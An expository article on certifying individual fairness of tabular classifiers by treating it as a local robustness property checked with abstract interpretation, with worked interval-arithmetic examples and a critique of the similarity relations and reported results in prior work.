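# Individual fairness as a robustness property: certifying that similar inputs receive similar predictions with abstract interpretation

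## Background: fairness for individuals, classifiers on tabular data, and abstract interpretation

Individual fairness requires a decision procedure to give the same decision, or nearly the same, to people who are alike in the respects that matter for that decision. In machine learning, the procedure is usually a classifier, a program that a training algorithm has fitted to past cases and that assigns each new case a label, such as "good credit risk" or "bad credit risk". Once someone specifies which people count as alike, individual fairness becomes a precise mathematical statement about the classifier (roughly, that certain changes to the input don't change the label), which one can try to prove. One way to do this is abstract interpretation, which computer scientists developed to prove facts about ordinary programs. It replaces single inputs with descriptions of whole sets of inputs and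 runs the program on those descriptions.

### Similar people, similar outcomes

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave the principle its standard mathematical form. They start from a set of individuals and a set of possible outcomes, in the simplest case just "refuse" and "accept". A classifier M assigns each person x a probability distribution M(x) over the outcomes, and a random draw from that distribution settles the case. A distance d(x, y) measures how different two people are for the task at hand. For a loan it might reflect the difference in their ability to repay. The classifier is fair if every pair of people satisfies

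$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y),$$

where D is a distance between distributions. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition: the outputs may lie no further apart than the inputs. One choice for D is the statistical distance, which adds up the differences in probability over all outcomes and halves the sum:

$$D_{tv}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{a} |P(a) - Q(a)|.$$

If a bank accepts one applicant with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.7, the statistical distance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. The bank meets the condition for this pair only if the two applicants are at least 0.1 apart.

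A deterministic classifier puts all the probability on one label, so the distance between two of its outputs is either 0 or 1, and the condition forces the same label on any two people less than 1 apart. This constraint carries along chains of people, so if Ann is 0.5 from Bob and Bob is 0.5 from Carla, all three must get the same label, even if Ann and Carla are 1 apart. A randomised classifier can let the chance of acceptance fall gradually from Ann to Carla. Most classifiers used in practice are deterministic, and work on certifying them uses a coarser version of the principle, in which each pair of people is either similar or not, and similar people must get the same label.

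More than one classifier can satisfy the condition, including a trivial one that gives everybody the same distribution. Dwork and colleagues therefore use a linear program to find the fair classifier that minimises the decision-maker's loss. The condition also leaves the distance d unspecified, although d determines which classifiers count as fair. Dwork and colleagues want d to be public and open to dispute, and they expect that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. They admit that justifying the assumption that such a metric is available is among the hardest parts of their framework.

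Group fairness, the main alternative, compares averages. Its simplest version, statistical parity, requires that a protected group receive each outcome at the same rate as the population as a whole. Equalized odds, a common variant, compares the groups' error rates. In *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020) grant that such notions need no assumptions about the data and are easy to certify, but object that they guarantee nothing to an individual. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a firm whose auditor checks that it interviews enough minority candidates. The firm can satisfy parity by inviting weak minority candidates and ignoring the strong ones, and can later cite the poor interviews as a reason not to hire from that group. Individual fairness prevents this, provided that d places equally strong candidates close together whatever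 their group, because they must then have nearly equal chances of an invitation.

Individual fairness does not imply parity either. Dwork and colleagues showed that when D is the statistical distance and d is a metric that never exceeds 1, the largest gap in acceptance rates that an individually fair classifier can have between two groups equals the earthmover distance between them. This is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move for their distribution to match the other's. If d tracks credit scores, and one group has much lower scores than the other, the earthmover distance is large and a classifier can satisfy the Lipschitz condition while accepting the two groups at very different rates.

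### People as rows of numbers

Data for decisions about credit or bail usually come as a table, with a row for each case and a column for each feature. Features may be numerical (age, income) or categorical (occupation, race). Most classifiers compute with numbers, so the table needs some preparation before training. Ruoss and colleagues shift and scale each numerical feature to have mean zero and variance one, so one unit equals one standard deviation, which is about 13 years for age in the Adult dataset. They also drop rows and columns with missing values and set aside part of the data as a test set, which they don't use for training.

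Categorical features are one-hot encoded, so a feature with k possible values becomes k bits, exactly one of which is 1. For example, the colours red, green and blue become (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Pal, Ranzato and colleagues point out in *Abstract Interpretation-based Feature Importance for Support Vector Machines* that numbering the colours 1, 2 and 3 instead would impose an order on values that have none, which often makes the classifier biased or inaccurate. One-hot encoding does make the table wider, and it introduces many bit patterns, such as (1, 1, 0), that don't correspond to any valid input.

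Five datasets recur throughout research on certifying individual fairness. The figures below come from *Fairness-Aware Training of Decision Trees by Abstract Interpretation* (Ranzato, Urban and Zanella, 2021), which uses the data preparation steps of Ruoss and colleagues. Features are counted after one-hot encoding, and "positive" refers to one of the two labels in each task.

| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | Features | Test-set size | Positive |
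|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | whether a person in the 1994 US census data earns over $50,000 a year | 103 | 15,060 | 24.6% |
| Compas | whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will reoffend within two years | 371 | 1,056 | 55.6% |
| Crime | whether a US community has more violent crime than the median | 147 | 399 | 49.6% |
| German | whether a person is a good or bad credit risk | 56 | 200 | 71.0% |
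| Health | a patient's ten-year mortality risk, from physician records and insurance claims | 110 | 43,683 | 68.0% |

Each row of the Crime dataset is a community, so "individual" fairness there concerns the equal treatment of similar places. The German test set has only 200 people, so each person changes a percentage by half a point. In several datasets, one label is much more common than the other. A classifier that labels everyone in Adult as earning $50,000 or less is right 75.4% of the time and perfectly fair to individuals under any definition of similarity, because it never treats two people differently. A high fairness score therefore means little without some sign that the classifier has learned to tell people apart. For this reason, Ranzato and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of positives and the share of negatives that the classifier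 gets right, and is 50% for any constant classifier.

### Why testing does not settle the matter

An obvious way to check a classifier is to vary an applicant's data slightly and see whether the label changes. A change proves that the classifier is unfair to that applicant, but if the label stays the same, the tester learns only about the variations tried. Ruoss and colleagues note that the set of people similar to a given person is generally infinite, since a numerical feature can take any value within the tolerance, so a tester cannot check them all one by one.

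A computer stores only finitely many numbers, but the standard double-precision format has 2⁵², or about 4.5 × 10¹⁵, between 1 and 2 alone. Three features that can each take that many values have around 10⁴⁷ combinations.

Testing only the extreme cases also fails. With n numerical features that can each go up or down to the limit of the tolerance, there are 2ⁿ extreme combinations, which is more than a million for n = 20. A classifier can also give all of them the same label but give a point between them a different one. Pal and colleagues construct a small classifier that labels a point (x₁, x₂) by the sign of 2x₁² + 2(2 + √2)x₂ + 1. Take the rectangle in which x₁ runs from −1 to 1 and x₂ from −1/(2 + √2) to 0. The expression equals 3 at the two upper corners and 1 at the two lower corners, so all four get the positive label. At the midpoint of the lower edge it equals −1, so that point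 gets the negative label.

Another option is to compare each person only with the most similar people in the dataset. Ranzato and colleagues describe two earlier methods for training fair decision trees that define fairness this way. The check is finite and takes little compute, but it covers only people in the dataset and leaves out similar people outside it, such as future applicants. Including them requires reasoning about all possible similar people at once.

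### Computing with sets

Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot set out abstract interpretation in a 1977 paper on the analysis of programs. To illustrate the idea, suppose we keep only the sign of each number in a calculation, so that "positive" stands for every number above zero. A positive number times a negative one is always negative, so the signs are enough to find the sign of a product. They don't always determine the sign of a sum. 5 + (−3) is positive but 3 + (−5) is negative, so the only safe answer to "positive plus negative" is "could be anything".

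More generally, an abstract domain is a family of symbolic descriptions, or abstract values, together with a function γ that maps each abstract value a to the set γ(a) of concrete values for which it stands. Let f be an ordinary operation and f♯ its counterpart on abstract values. The counterpart is sound if, for every a,

$$\{ f(x) \mid x \in \gamma(a) \} \subseteq \gamma(f^{\sharp}(a)).$$

The abstract result covers every output that f can produce from the inputs in γ(a). It may also cover outputs that f cannot produce from them, so it is called an over-approximation. f♯ is complete if the abstract result always contains exactly the outputs that f can produce. For an operation with several arguments, such as addition, the definitions let each argument range over its own set independently.

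If every step of a calculation has a sound counterpart, running the counterparts in sequence is sound for the entire calculation, because the set that enters each step contains every value that could arise there. A large classifier may use only a few kinds of operation, so one can analyse it by supplying a sound version of each kind.

Completeness is harder to achieve. Patrick Cousot's web page *Abstract Interpretation* explains that an incomplete analysis can raise false alarms, reporting a possible violation when no run of the program commits one. No tool can be complete for all programs, because the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Classifiers can be much simpler than general programs. A decision tree is a fixed set of comparisons without loops, and Ranzato and colleagues have an analysis of single trees that is complete for numerical features.

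### Boxes, and a calculation by hand

The abstract domain that appears most often in this field is the box, or hyper-rectangle, which gives each feature its own interval. The box ([l₁, u₁], …, [lₙ, uₙ]) stands for all points whose first feature lies between l₁ and u₁, whose second lies between l₂ and u₂, and so on. To compute with boxes one needs rules for arithmetic on intervals. Pal and colleagues state the two basic ones:

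$$[l_1, u_1] + [l_2, u_2] = [l_1 + l_2,\; u_1 + u_2],$$

$$[l_1, u_1] \cdot [l_2, u_2] = [\min P,\; \max P], \quad P = \{ab \mid a \in \{l_1, u_1\},\ b \in \{l_2, u_2\}\}.$$

The product uses all four combinations of endpoints because multiplying by a negative number reverses their order. For example, [−1, 2] · [3, 4] is [−4, 8], where the lower endpoint comes from −1 times 4. A constant c counts as the interval [c, c].

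Now take a toy lender that computes the score 2 · income − debt, with both features in standardised units, and accepts an applicant when the score is above zero. An applicant has income 0.8 and debt 0.2, hence a score of 1.4, and the lender accepts. Let a similar person be anyone whose income and debt each differ from these by at most 0.3. The box of similar people is income in [0.5, 1.1] and debt in [−0.1, 0.5], and the analysis runs as follows:

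- 2 · [0.5, 1.1] = [1.0, 2.2]
- −1 · [−0.1, 0.5] = [−0.5, 0.1]
- [1.0, 2.2] + [−0.5, 0.1] = [0.5, 2.3]

Every score in the last interval is above zero, which completes a three-line proof that the lender accepts all of the infinitely many possible applicants who are similar to this one.

A second applicant has income 0.4 and debt 0.1, so their score is 0.7. The same steps give the interval [−0.2, 1.6], which includes scores on both sides of zero, so the analysis cannot certify this person. Here there is a real violation of individual fairness, because a similar person with income 0.1 and debt 0.4 has a score of −0.2, and the lender refuses them.

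False alarms appear as soon as a feature enters a calculation more than once. Suppose the lender's program computes the same score as 3 · income − income − debt. For the first applicant, the intervals for the three terms are now [1.5, 3.3], [−1.1, −0.5] and [−0.5, 0.1], which add up to [−0.1, 2.9]. The analysis can no longer certify the applicant, although the lender's decisions are the same as before. The lower end, −0.1, would require an income of 0.5 in the first term and 1.1 in the second, which is impossible. Each operation is exact on its own, but the addition treats the two income terms as if they could vary independently. Pal and colleagues call this the dependency problem. In their simplest example, x lies in [−c, c] and interval arithmetic puts x − x in [−2c, 2c], although x − x is always 0.

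This problem is common in real classifiers, because a neural network or a support vector machine (a classifier that compares each input with selected training examples) may use the same feature in dozens of intermediate sums. Richer abstract domains track some of the relationships between these sums, but they usually require more computation. A sound analysis may fail to certify a person whom the classifier treats fairly, but it never certifies one whom the classifier treats unfairly. The share of a test set that it certifies is therefore a lower bound on the share that the classifier treats fairly.

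## Stating individual fairness as a local robustness condition

Certifying a classifier by abstract interpretation requires a set of inputs and a claim about the labels the classifier gives them. The Lipschitz condition instead applies to pairs of people, and limits how much their output distributions can differ according to the distance between the two people. It can be put in the form needed for certification by replacing the distance between people with a yes-or-no similarity relation, and the distributions with labels. Both replacements lose information, the second much more than the first.

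### From a distance to a relation

Some authors had already loosened the Lipschitz condition for other reasons. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) adds a small constant to the right-hand side, so that even two people at distance zero may get slightly different outputs. John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020), in *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*, use two thresholds instead: whenever d(x, x′) ≤ τ, the outputs must satisfy D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ η. The only remaining job of d is to sort pairs into those that the condition restricts and those that it leaves alone. So one can write down the result of the sorting and forget the distance:

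$$S = \{(x, x') \mid d(x, x') \le \tau\}.$$

Ranzato and colleagues derive their similarity relation S from a distance in this way. S is just a set of pairs, so it can also come directly from a rule such as "identical except for race".

The relation records whether two applicants are similar, but not how similar they are. With τ = 0.3, it restricts a pair at distance 0.29 as much as a pair at distance 0.01, and it doesn't restrict a pair at distance 0.31. The Lipschitz condition would allow these pairs output gaps of up to 0.29, 0.01 and 0.31.

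### From probabilities to labels

The distance between two labels is either 0 or 1, so John and colleagues set η = 0 for classifiers, which requires similar people to get the same label.

Suppose a model estimates that one applicant will repay a loan with probability 0.505 and another with probability 0.495, and that the distance between the applicants is 0.01. A bank that accepts each applicant with the estimated probability satisfies the Lipschitz condition for this pair, because the statistical distance between the two distributions over accepting and refusing is 0.01. If the bank instead accepts everyone whose estimated probability is at least 0.5, it accepts the first applicant and refuses the second. The statistical distance is then 1, a hundred times what the condition allows.

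The label version also counts applicants with estimates of 0.51 and 0.99 as equally treated, because both get "accept". If the bank then uses the same estimates to set interest rates, a certificate about labels doesn't cover those rates.

Moving the cut-off only changes which applicants it separates. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove a version of this for a setting in which people can spend resources to improve their features before the decision. Even if the right-hand side is allowed to be any constant multiple of the distance, a fixed cut-off violates the condition for some pair of people, provided that the score always changes at some minimum rate as the distance between people grows. A random cut-off can satisfy the condition if no narrow range of values is too likely.

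Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, analyse the simplest random cut-off, a single number r drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and applied to everyone. The two applicants above get different labels only if r falls between 0.495 and 0.505, which has probability 0.01, as the Lipschitz condition permits. However, this fairness holds only before r is drawn. Once the bank has drawn r = 0.5 and put that classifier into use, it accepts one applicant and rejects the other. Wu and colleagues also show that choosing at random from N deterministic classifiers can't avoid the problem entirely, because if the input space is convex and at least one of the N is not constant, the Lipschitz condition needs an additive allowance of at least 1/N. For a single classifier the allowance is 1, which makes the condition true of any classifier.

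A deterministic classifier that makes any distinctions will treat some nearly identical people differently. Wu and colleagues point out that randomising has its own drawback, since the same person can apply twice and get different answers.

### Fairness as stability

After both replacements, the property for one individual x and a classifier C with input space X reads

$$\text{fair}(C, x, S) \iff \forall x' \in X:\ (x, x') \in S \Rightarrow C(x') = C(x).$$

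X contains every possible row of the table. Ranzato and colleagues let C return a set of labels, because labels can tie when several trees vote. Fairness then requires C to return the same set for x and for everyone similar to x.

Researchers who study the reliability of classifiers have a property of the same form. Let P be a function that assigns each input x a region P(x) of altered inputs. The classifier is stable on that region if

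$$\text{stable}(C, x, P) \iff \forall x' \in P(x):\ C(x') = C(x).$$

Now let P be the function that collects everyone similar to x, which gives the similar set P_S(x) = {x′ ∈ X | (x, x′) ∈ S}. By definition x′ lies in P_S(x) exactly when (x, x′) lies in S, so the two formulas impose the same requirement on the same inputs:

$$\text{fair}(C, x, S) \iff \text{stable}(C, x, P_S).$$

The proof is a substitution, but it means that any tool that proves stability on a region also proves individual fairness when given P_S(x) as the region. Ranzato and colleagues reuse their stability analyser for decision trees in this way. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), also presents the search for two similar inputs with different outcomes alongside robustness verification.

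Fairness to one person can require giving the same label to two others who are similar to that person but not to each other, as with Ann, Bob and Carla.

### How fairness differs from robustness

Ranzato and colleagues define robustness as stability plus a correct label, whereas fairness requires only stability. If a bank refuses an applicant who would have repaid, and also refuses everyone similar, its decision is fair to that applicant but not robust. An auditor can therefore check fairness before anyone knows the applicant's true outcome, as is usually the case when a loan application arrives. It also means there is no particular reason to expect a training algorithm that only maximises accuracy to produce a fair classifier.

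The two properties can even conflict. If one of two similar applicants later repays and the other defaults, a classifier can't be robust at both, because it would have to predict each outcome correctly while giving both applicants the same label. It can still be fair to both, but it will then be wrong about one of them. This conflict rarely comes up in research on attacks, because the changes studied there usually preserve the correct label, whereas similar people can have different correct labels. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) describes a typical attack as changing an image imperceptibly or altering its brightness, and a slightly brighter picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog.

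This difference arises because the regions are chosen for different reasons. A robustness region describes what an attacker or a noisy sensor might do to one input, while a fairness region expresses a judgement about which people deserve the same treatment. In the fairness case, x′ is another possible person, and no one has to tamper with x to produce it. A fairness region can therefore have an unusual shape compared with those in attack research, which often let every feature change by the same small amount. John and colleagues give each group of features its own tolerance, where zero requires an exact match and infinity allows any difference. A region for "same qualifications, any gender" uses only these two values, with zero for qualifications and infinity for gender.

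### Comparing and combining relations

Since everything depends on S, it helps to know what a result for one relation implies for another. Suppose that C is fair to x for S, and that S′ is a smaller relation, S′ ⊆ S. Anyone similar to x under S′ is also similar under S and therefore gets the label C(x). So

$$\text{fair}(C, x, S) \wedge S' \subseteq S \ \Rightarrow\ \text{fair}(C, x, S').$$

A certificate for a tolerance of 0.3 also covers 0.2 and 0.1. Ranzato and colleagues call this anti-monotonicity, though an earlier version of their paper, *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (Ranzato, Urban and Zanella, 2021), uses "monotonicity" for the same implication. Counterexamples carry over in the opposite direction, so a similar person with a different label at tolerance 0.1 is still a counterexample at 0.3.

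In terms of distances, the implication looks reversed. Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, note that a model that is fair under one metric is fair under any larger one. A larger metric puts fewer pairs within the threshold, so it corresponds to a smaller relation. They also look for the smallest metric under which a given model is fair. If the metric can take any form, it is the distance between the model's outputs. The largest relation for which a deterministic classifier C is fair everywhere is therefore "C gives both people the same label". Every classifier, however prejudiced, is individually fair under that relation, so calling a classifier individually fair is uninformative unless S is specified.

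Relations also combine. For any S₁ and S₂,

$$\text{fair}(C, x, S_1 \cup S_2) \iff \text{fair}(C, x, S_1) \wedge \text{fair}(C, x, S_2).$$

A person is similar to x under the union if and only if they are similar under S₁ or S₂, so the similar set for the union is P_{S₁}(x) ∪ P_{S₂}(x). C gives everyone in this set the label C(x) exactly when it does so in both parts. The same argument works for any number of relations. An analyst can therefore split a complicated similar set into simple pieces and certify each one separately, which is equivalent to certifying the whole set.

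The union of the two relations covers people who differ from x in either permitted way, but not people who differ in both. Suppose a lender computes 2 · income − debt, subtracts 0.4 if the applicant is a woman, and accepts scores above zero. A man with income 0.4 and debt 0.1 scores 0.7. Lowering his income by 0.2 gives 0.3, and changing his gender also gives 0.3, so the lender is fair to him under each relation and hence under their union. But a woman with the same debt and an income lower by 0.2 scores −0.1, and the lender refuses her. To cover her, a relation must allow both changes at once, so certifying each change separately is not enough.

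### Why one cannot ask for fairness to everyone

So far, x has been a fixed individual. It seems natural to require fair(C, x, S) for every x in the input space, since the Lipschitz condition covers all pairs of people. John and colleagues and *Fairify* (2022) also treat individual fairness as a global requirement, in contrast to robustness around a single input. Whether a useful classifier can meet this requirement depends on the similarity relation.

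If two inputs count as similar whenever each feature differs by at most some τ > 0, and each feature ranges over an interval, then a classifier C that is fair everywhere must be constant. The straight line between any two people a and b can be divided into steps in which no feature changes by more than τ. Neighbouring points are then similar, so C gives them the same label, and therefore C(a) = C(b). The number of steps can be small. If all features run from −3 to 3 in standardised units and τ is 0.3, at most 20 steps connect the poorest and most indebted applicant to the richest and least indebted one, because all features can change at the same time.

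The argument works in any connected space, even without straight lines. Call a point reachable if a finite chain of similar pairs leads to it from a. Every point within τ of a reachable point is also reachable, and every point within τ of an unreachable point is also unreachable. The reachable and unreachable points therefore form two open sets, meaning that each set contains a small neighbourhood of each of its points. A connected space can't be the union of two disjoint, non-empty open sets. Since a is reachable, the unreachable set must be empty.

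The same result appears in research on robustness. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves it for real-valued features by following a path between two points with different labels. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) observes that any model that isn't "entirely degenerate" has points arbitrarily close to a decision boundary.

If some features may vary by a tolerance while the others must match, the chain argument still applies among people who share the same fixed features, so the label can depend only on those features. If the numerical features vary and the categorical ones stay fixed, a lender who is fair to everyone has to ignore income and debt but may still decide by occupation or gender. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, likewise observe that when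 a network passes earlier methods that divide the input space by category, its predicted class can change only when a categorical value does.

One of those methods is the subject of Khedr and Shoukry's *CertiFair* (2022). They trained neural networks on the Adult data, let numerical features (scaled to run from 0 to 1) differ by a tolerance, and reported a local score for fairness around the training data. They also reported a global score, which is the share of combinations of categorical values that contain no counterexample. At a tolerance of 0.03 the local score was 100% and the global score 65.98%, and at 0.05 the figures were 81.42% and 6.40%. Khedr and Shoukry conclude that local scores can mislead about the model as a whole, which is true. But by the chain argument, a combination passes only if the network gives one label to everybody in it, whatever their age or working hours. A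 low global score may therefore mean little more than that the network uses its numerical features. (At 0.02 the global score was only 6.56%, far below the score at 0.03. Anti-monotonicity rules this out for a single network and a verifier that always finishes, so the figures presumably come from separately trained networks.)

A relation that permits only a change of gender or race, by contrast, is an equivalence relation: everyone is similar to themselves, similarity runs both ways, and if Ann differs from Bob only in gender and Bob from Carl only in gender, then Ann differs from Carl in gender at most. A chain of similar people therefore never reaches anyone who wasn't already similar to the first. A classifier is fair to everyone exactly when the sensitive attribute never affects the label, however it uses the other features. *FairQuant* (2024) defines this property both for one input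 and for the whole input domain. The global version is a reasonable requirement here, but a weak one because, as Khedr and Shoukry point out, other features often predict the sensitive attribute.

In all these cases, a classifier is fair to everyone exactly when it is constant on each set of people connected by chains of similar pairs. These sets are very large under a numerical tolerance and small under a purely categorical relation. For whole numbers, such as age in years, their size depends on whether the tolerance is large enough to reach the next value.

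Researchers who want a global guarantee with numerical tolerances have to weaken the property, for instance by exempting inputs about which the model is unsure. Athavale and colleagues, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, and more recently *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) take this approach. More often, researchers keep the property unchanged and certify it for one person at a time, as Ruoss and colleagues do. They aim for a high probability that the classifier is fair to a randomly chosen person, and estimate that probability by the share of a test set they can certify.

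Izza and Marques-Silva describe a one-feature classifier, trained on the points 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, that switches from label 0 to label 1 at about 0.695. No positive tolerance makes it fair everywhere. At a tolerance of 0.1, it is fair to four of the five training points, all except 0.7. At 0.3, it is fair to three, because 0.4 is also within 0.3 of the boundary. Izza and Marques-Silva call certification efforts "necessarily futile". That is right if every possible input must have a certificate, but the proofs of fairness for the four points at a tolerance of 0.1 still hold.

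Fixing x also makes the proof easier. The global property concerns pairs of inputs, so Athavale and colleagues have to run two copies of the network and search over both inputs at once. With x fixed, its label is known, only x′ varies, and a single pass over P_S(x) can be enough. However, a proof for one person implies nothing about people outside that person's similar set. A new applicant needs a new certificate, which the lender can compute when the application arrives if the analysis is fast enough.

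## Choosing a similarity relation that means something

A certificate for one person is only as meaningful as the relation S that defines who is similar to them. If S leaves out people who deserve the same decision, or includes people who don't, the proof is still valid but has little to do with fairness. Most certification experiments use four relations that Ruoss and colleagues proposed for neural networks and Ranzato and colleagues then adopted for decision trees. Using any of them means assuming that certain people deserve the same decision, and some of these assumptions are hard to defend.

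### The four relations

Let N be the set of numerical features that may vary, and K the set of one-hot bits that encode the sensitive categories, such as gender. The noise relation is

$$S_{noise} = \{(x, x') : |x_i - x'_i| \le \tau \text{ for } i \in N,\ \ x_i = x'_i \text{ for } i \notin N\}.$$

Anyone who adopts this relation claims that numerical differences up to τ are irrelevant, even if they occur in every feature at once and all count against the same person. The relation has no special connection to protected groups. A lender who refuses every woman meets the fairness condition for every woman, because the relation holds gender fixed and so compares women only with other women.

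The categorical relation lets the sensitive attributes change freely and fixes everything else:

$$S_{cat} = \{(x, x') : x_i = x'_i \text{ for } i \notin K\}.$$

The claim here is that the attributes in K are irrelevant between people who match in all other respects. Ruoss and colleagues vary gender on Adult and German, race on Compas, and the state where a community is located on Crime. On Health they vary both gender and age group, which implies that two patients with otherwise identical records should get the same prediction of ten-year mortality whatever their ages, and few doctors would agree with that.

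The conditional relation uses a different tolerance on each side of a threshold t for some feature a. If S₁ and S₂ are two noise relations, then

$$S_{cond} = \{(x, x') \in S_1 : x_a \le t,\ x'_a \le t\} \,\cup\, \{(x, x') \in S_2 : x_a > t,\ x'_a > t\}.$$

On Adult, a is age, t is the median of 37, and the tolerance is 0.2 standard deviations up to the median and 0.4 above it. It is reasonable to assume that a year matters more at 25 than at 55 for predicting income. Strangely, though, the threshold means that a 37-year-old and a 38-year-old are never similar, while a 38-year-old and a 43-year-old can be.

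The combined relation allows both numerical noise and a categorical change. Its definition is ambiguous, and the reason is easier to see after looking at the sizes of the tolerances.

### Tolerances in years and dollars

Ruoss et al. and Ranzato et al. set τ = 0.3 standard deviations for the noise relation. On Adult, this is 3.95 years of age. The census records age in whole years, so two similar people in the data can be at most three years apart. The two tolerances in the conditional relation are 2.63 and 5.26 years.

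Pal and colleagues instead scale each feature to the range 0 to 1 and use a tolerance of 0.05, or 5% of the feature's range. The two conventions can give quite different results. Suppose nine people in ten have no capital gains and the tenth has gains of $10,000. The standard deviation is then $3,000, so the first convention allows a difference of $900 and the second $500. Neither figure is based on how much capital gains should matter. Because the two lines of work use different similarity relations, comparing their "noise" scores directly is a mistake.

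Translating a tolerance back into its original unit is a useful check, and it exposes an error in the published figures for German. Ruoss and colleagues and Ranzato and colleagues both give the conditional tolerances of 0.2 and 0.4 as 0.24 and 0.47 years, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.2 years. By Chebyshev's inequality, at least eight in nine borrowers would then be within 3.6 years of the mean age. The mean is always within one standard deviation of the median, which is 33, so these borrowers would all be between 28 and 38 years old. The most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point, because 2.4 and 4.7 years would imply a standard deviation of about 12 years, close to the figure for Adult.

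Ruoss and colleagues make a similar slip for Law School, a sixth dataset in their experiments. They convert a tolerance of 0.4 into 0.1694 grade points but one of 0.2 into 0.847, when half of 0.1694 is 0.0847. The analysis runs on standardised values, so the scores are probably unaffected. But anyone who relied on the printed figures for German would conclude that the relation only links borrowers of exactly the same age, since both tolerances are less than a year.

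### Either change, or both at once?

Ranzato and colleagues define the combined relation as the union of S_noise and S_cat, and Pal and colleagues write it with a logical "or". The union leaves out people who differ from x in both ways at once. Yet Ranzato and colleagues describe the relation in words as allowing numerical differences while the other attributes are equal "except some categorical features", which suggests both changes together. Ruoss and colleagues are explicit. In their example, two people are similar if every categorical attribute except race is equal and every numerical attribute differs by at most a constant α, so race and income can change at the same time. In the notation above, this is

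$$S_{both} = \{(x, x') : |x_i - x'_i| \le \tau \text{ for } i \in N,\ \ x_i = x'_i \text{ for } i \notin N \cup K\}.$$

The union is a subset of S_both, so a certificate for S_both is the stronger of the two.

Pal and colleagues' results on German show that the combined relation they tested is not a union. Fairness under a union requires fairness under both parts, so the number of people who fail under the union can't exceed the number who fail under noise plus the number who fail under the categorical change. For their linear support vector machine, the certified shares are 87.5% for noise, 94.5% for gender and 81.5% for the combined relation. In the test set of 200 people, 25 therefore fail under noise, 11 under gender and 37 under the combined relation, which is one more than a union allows. The percentages for Compas, which has 1,056 people, are rounded but still determine the counts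 to within one person.

| Dataset | Not certified: noise | Not certified: categorical | Most that could fail under the union | Fail under the relation tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 25 | 11 | 36 | 37 |
| Compas | 47 or 48 | 5 | 53 | 54 |

Imprecision in the analysis can't explain the excess, because Pal and colleagues found a concrete counterexample for everyone in the last column. Therefore, the relation they tested isn't the union as written. This fits their description of the software, which perturbs the numerical and categorical features together before running the classifier once.

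The excess of one understates the difference between the two relations. The union would fail at least the 25 people who fail under noise and at most 36, so between 1 and 12 of the 37 German borrowers fail only when both changes are combined. These borrowers' scores are far enough from the cut-off to withstand either change alone, but not both.

The results of Ranzato and colleagues for a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) on Crime contain a smaller anomaly. The forest scores 31.83% under noise and 32.08% under the combined relation, a difference of one community out of 399. Both versions of the combined relation contain the noise relation, so by anti-monotonicity the combined score cannot be higher if the results are exact and come from a single forest. One possible cause is a time limit that left some cases undecided, since the analysis took about two seconds per community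 here, compared with a few milliseconds or less on the other datasets.

### Changing gender and nothing else

The categorical relation compares each person with a copy that differs only in the sensitive attribute. This copy may not resemble any real person. For example, the Adult dataset has a household role column with values such as "husband" and "wife". If the analysis changes a married man's gender but not this column, it compares him with a female "husband", a combination that almost never occurs in the data and is probably a recording error where it does.

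Such imaginary people don't invalidate a certificate, because a classifier that gives everyone in the set the same label also gives the real people in it the same label. When certification fails, they weaken the evidence of unfairness, because the only counterexample may be someone who can't exist. A certificate also tells us little if everyone in the similar set apart from x is impossible.

On German, it isn't clear that the experiments changed gender. The original code list at the UCI Machine Learning Repository combines marital status and sex in one attribute, so a "gender" feature presumably comes from splitting that attribute. But according to the corrected documentation in the repository's *South German Credit* (2019), the original coding information contains severe errors, and nobody can recover sex from this attribute because single men share a code with women who are not single.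 If so, the certificate that the 11 borrowers in the table above lack is for a change between marital codes whose meaning is uncertain, not for a change of gender.

More seriously, the relation misses indirect discrimination. A lender who never looks at gender passes for every applicant, even if the lender relies on features that women have less often because they are women. The toy lender from earlier accepts applicants when 2 · income − debt is above zero. A woman with income 0 and debt 0.1 scores −0.1, and the lender refuses her. A man with the same income and debt gets the same score and the same refusal, so the lender is fair to her under S_cat. But suppose discrimination at work has lowered her income by 0.3. Had she been a man, her income would have been 0.3 and her score 0.5, and the lender would have accepted her.

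Counterfactual fairness makes this second comparison. It requires the same prediction for a person and for a counterfactual version of that person, with a different value of the sensitive attribute and all the changes that would have followed from it. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) stresses how much this differs from comparing two people who happen to match on every other feature, because the sensitive attribute must be the sole cause of any difference between the two versions. A review, *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), treats counterfactual fairness as a refinement of individual fairness in which the similar pairs are people and their counterfactual versions.

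This suggests a partial reply to the objection. The formula for individual fairness accepts any relation, so if a causal model can compute a person's counterpart, the analyst can put that pair into S and certify it like any other. But the causal model is hard to get. The outcome in the example depends on the figure of 0.3 (at 0.05 or below, the lender would have refused the man too), and in practice people would dispute that figure. An easier option is to let known proxies vary along with the sensitive attribute, for instance by adding the household role to K. This brings in more impossible people, but a logical constraint that swaps "husband" for "wife" whenever gender changes would exclude most of them.

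The categorical relation is still useful by itself. Yeom and Fredrikson give the example of a hiring model that is fair under a metric that puts two people at distance zero whenever they differ only in race. One can then conclude that the model doesn't directly use race to discriminate. This conclusion is modest but worthwhile, provided nobody reports it as an absence of discrimination.

### Too small and too large at the same time

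A numerical tolerance can be too small to include any other real person, or so large that people who differ in relevant ways count as similar. With many features, the same tolerance can have both problems.

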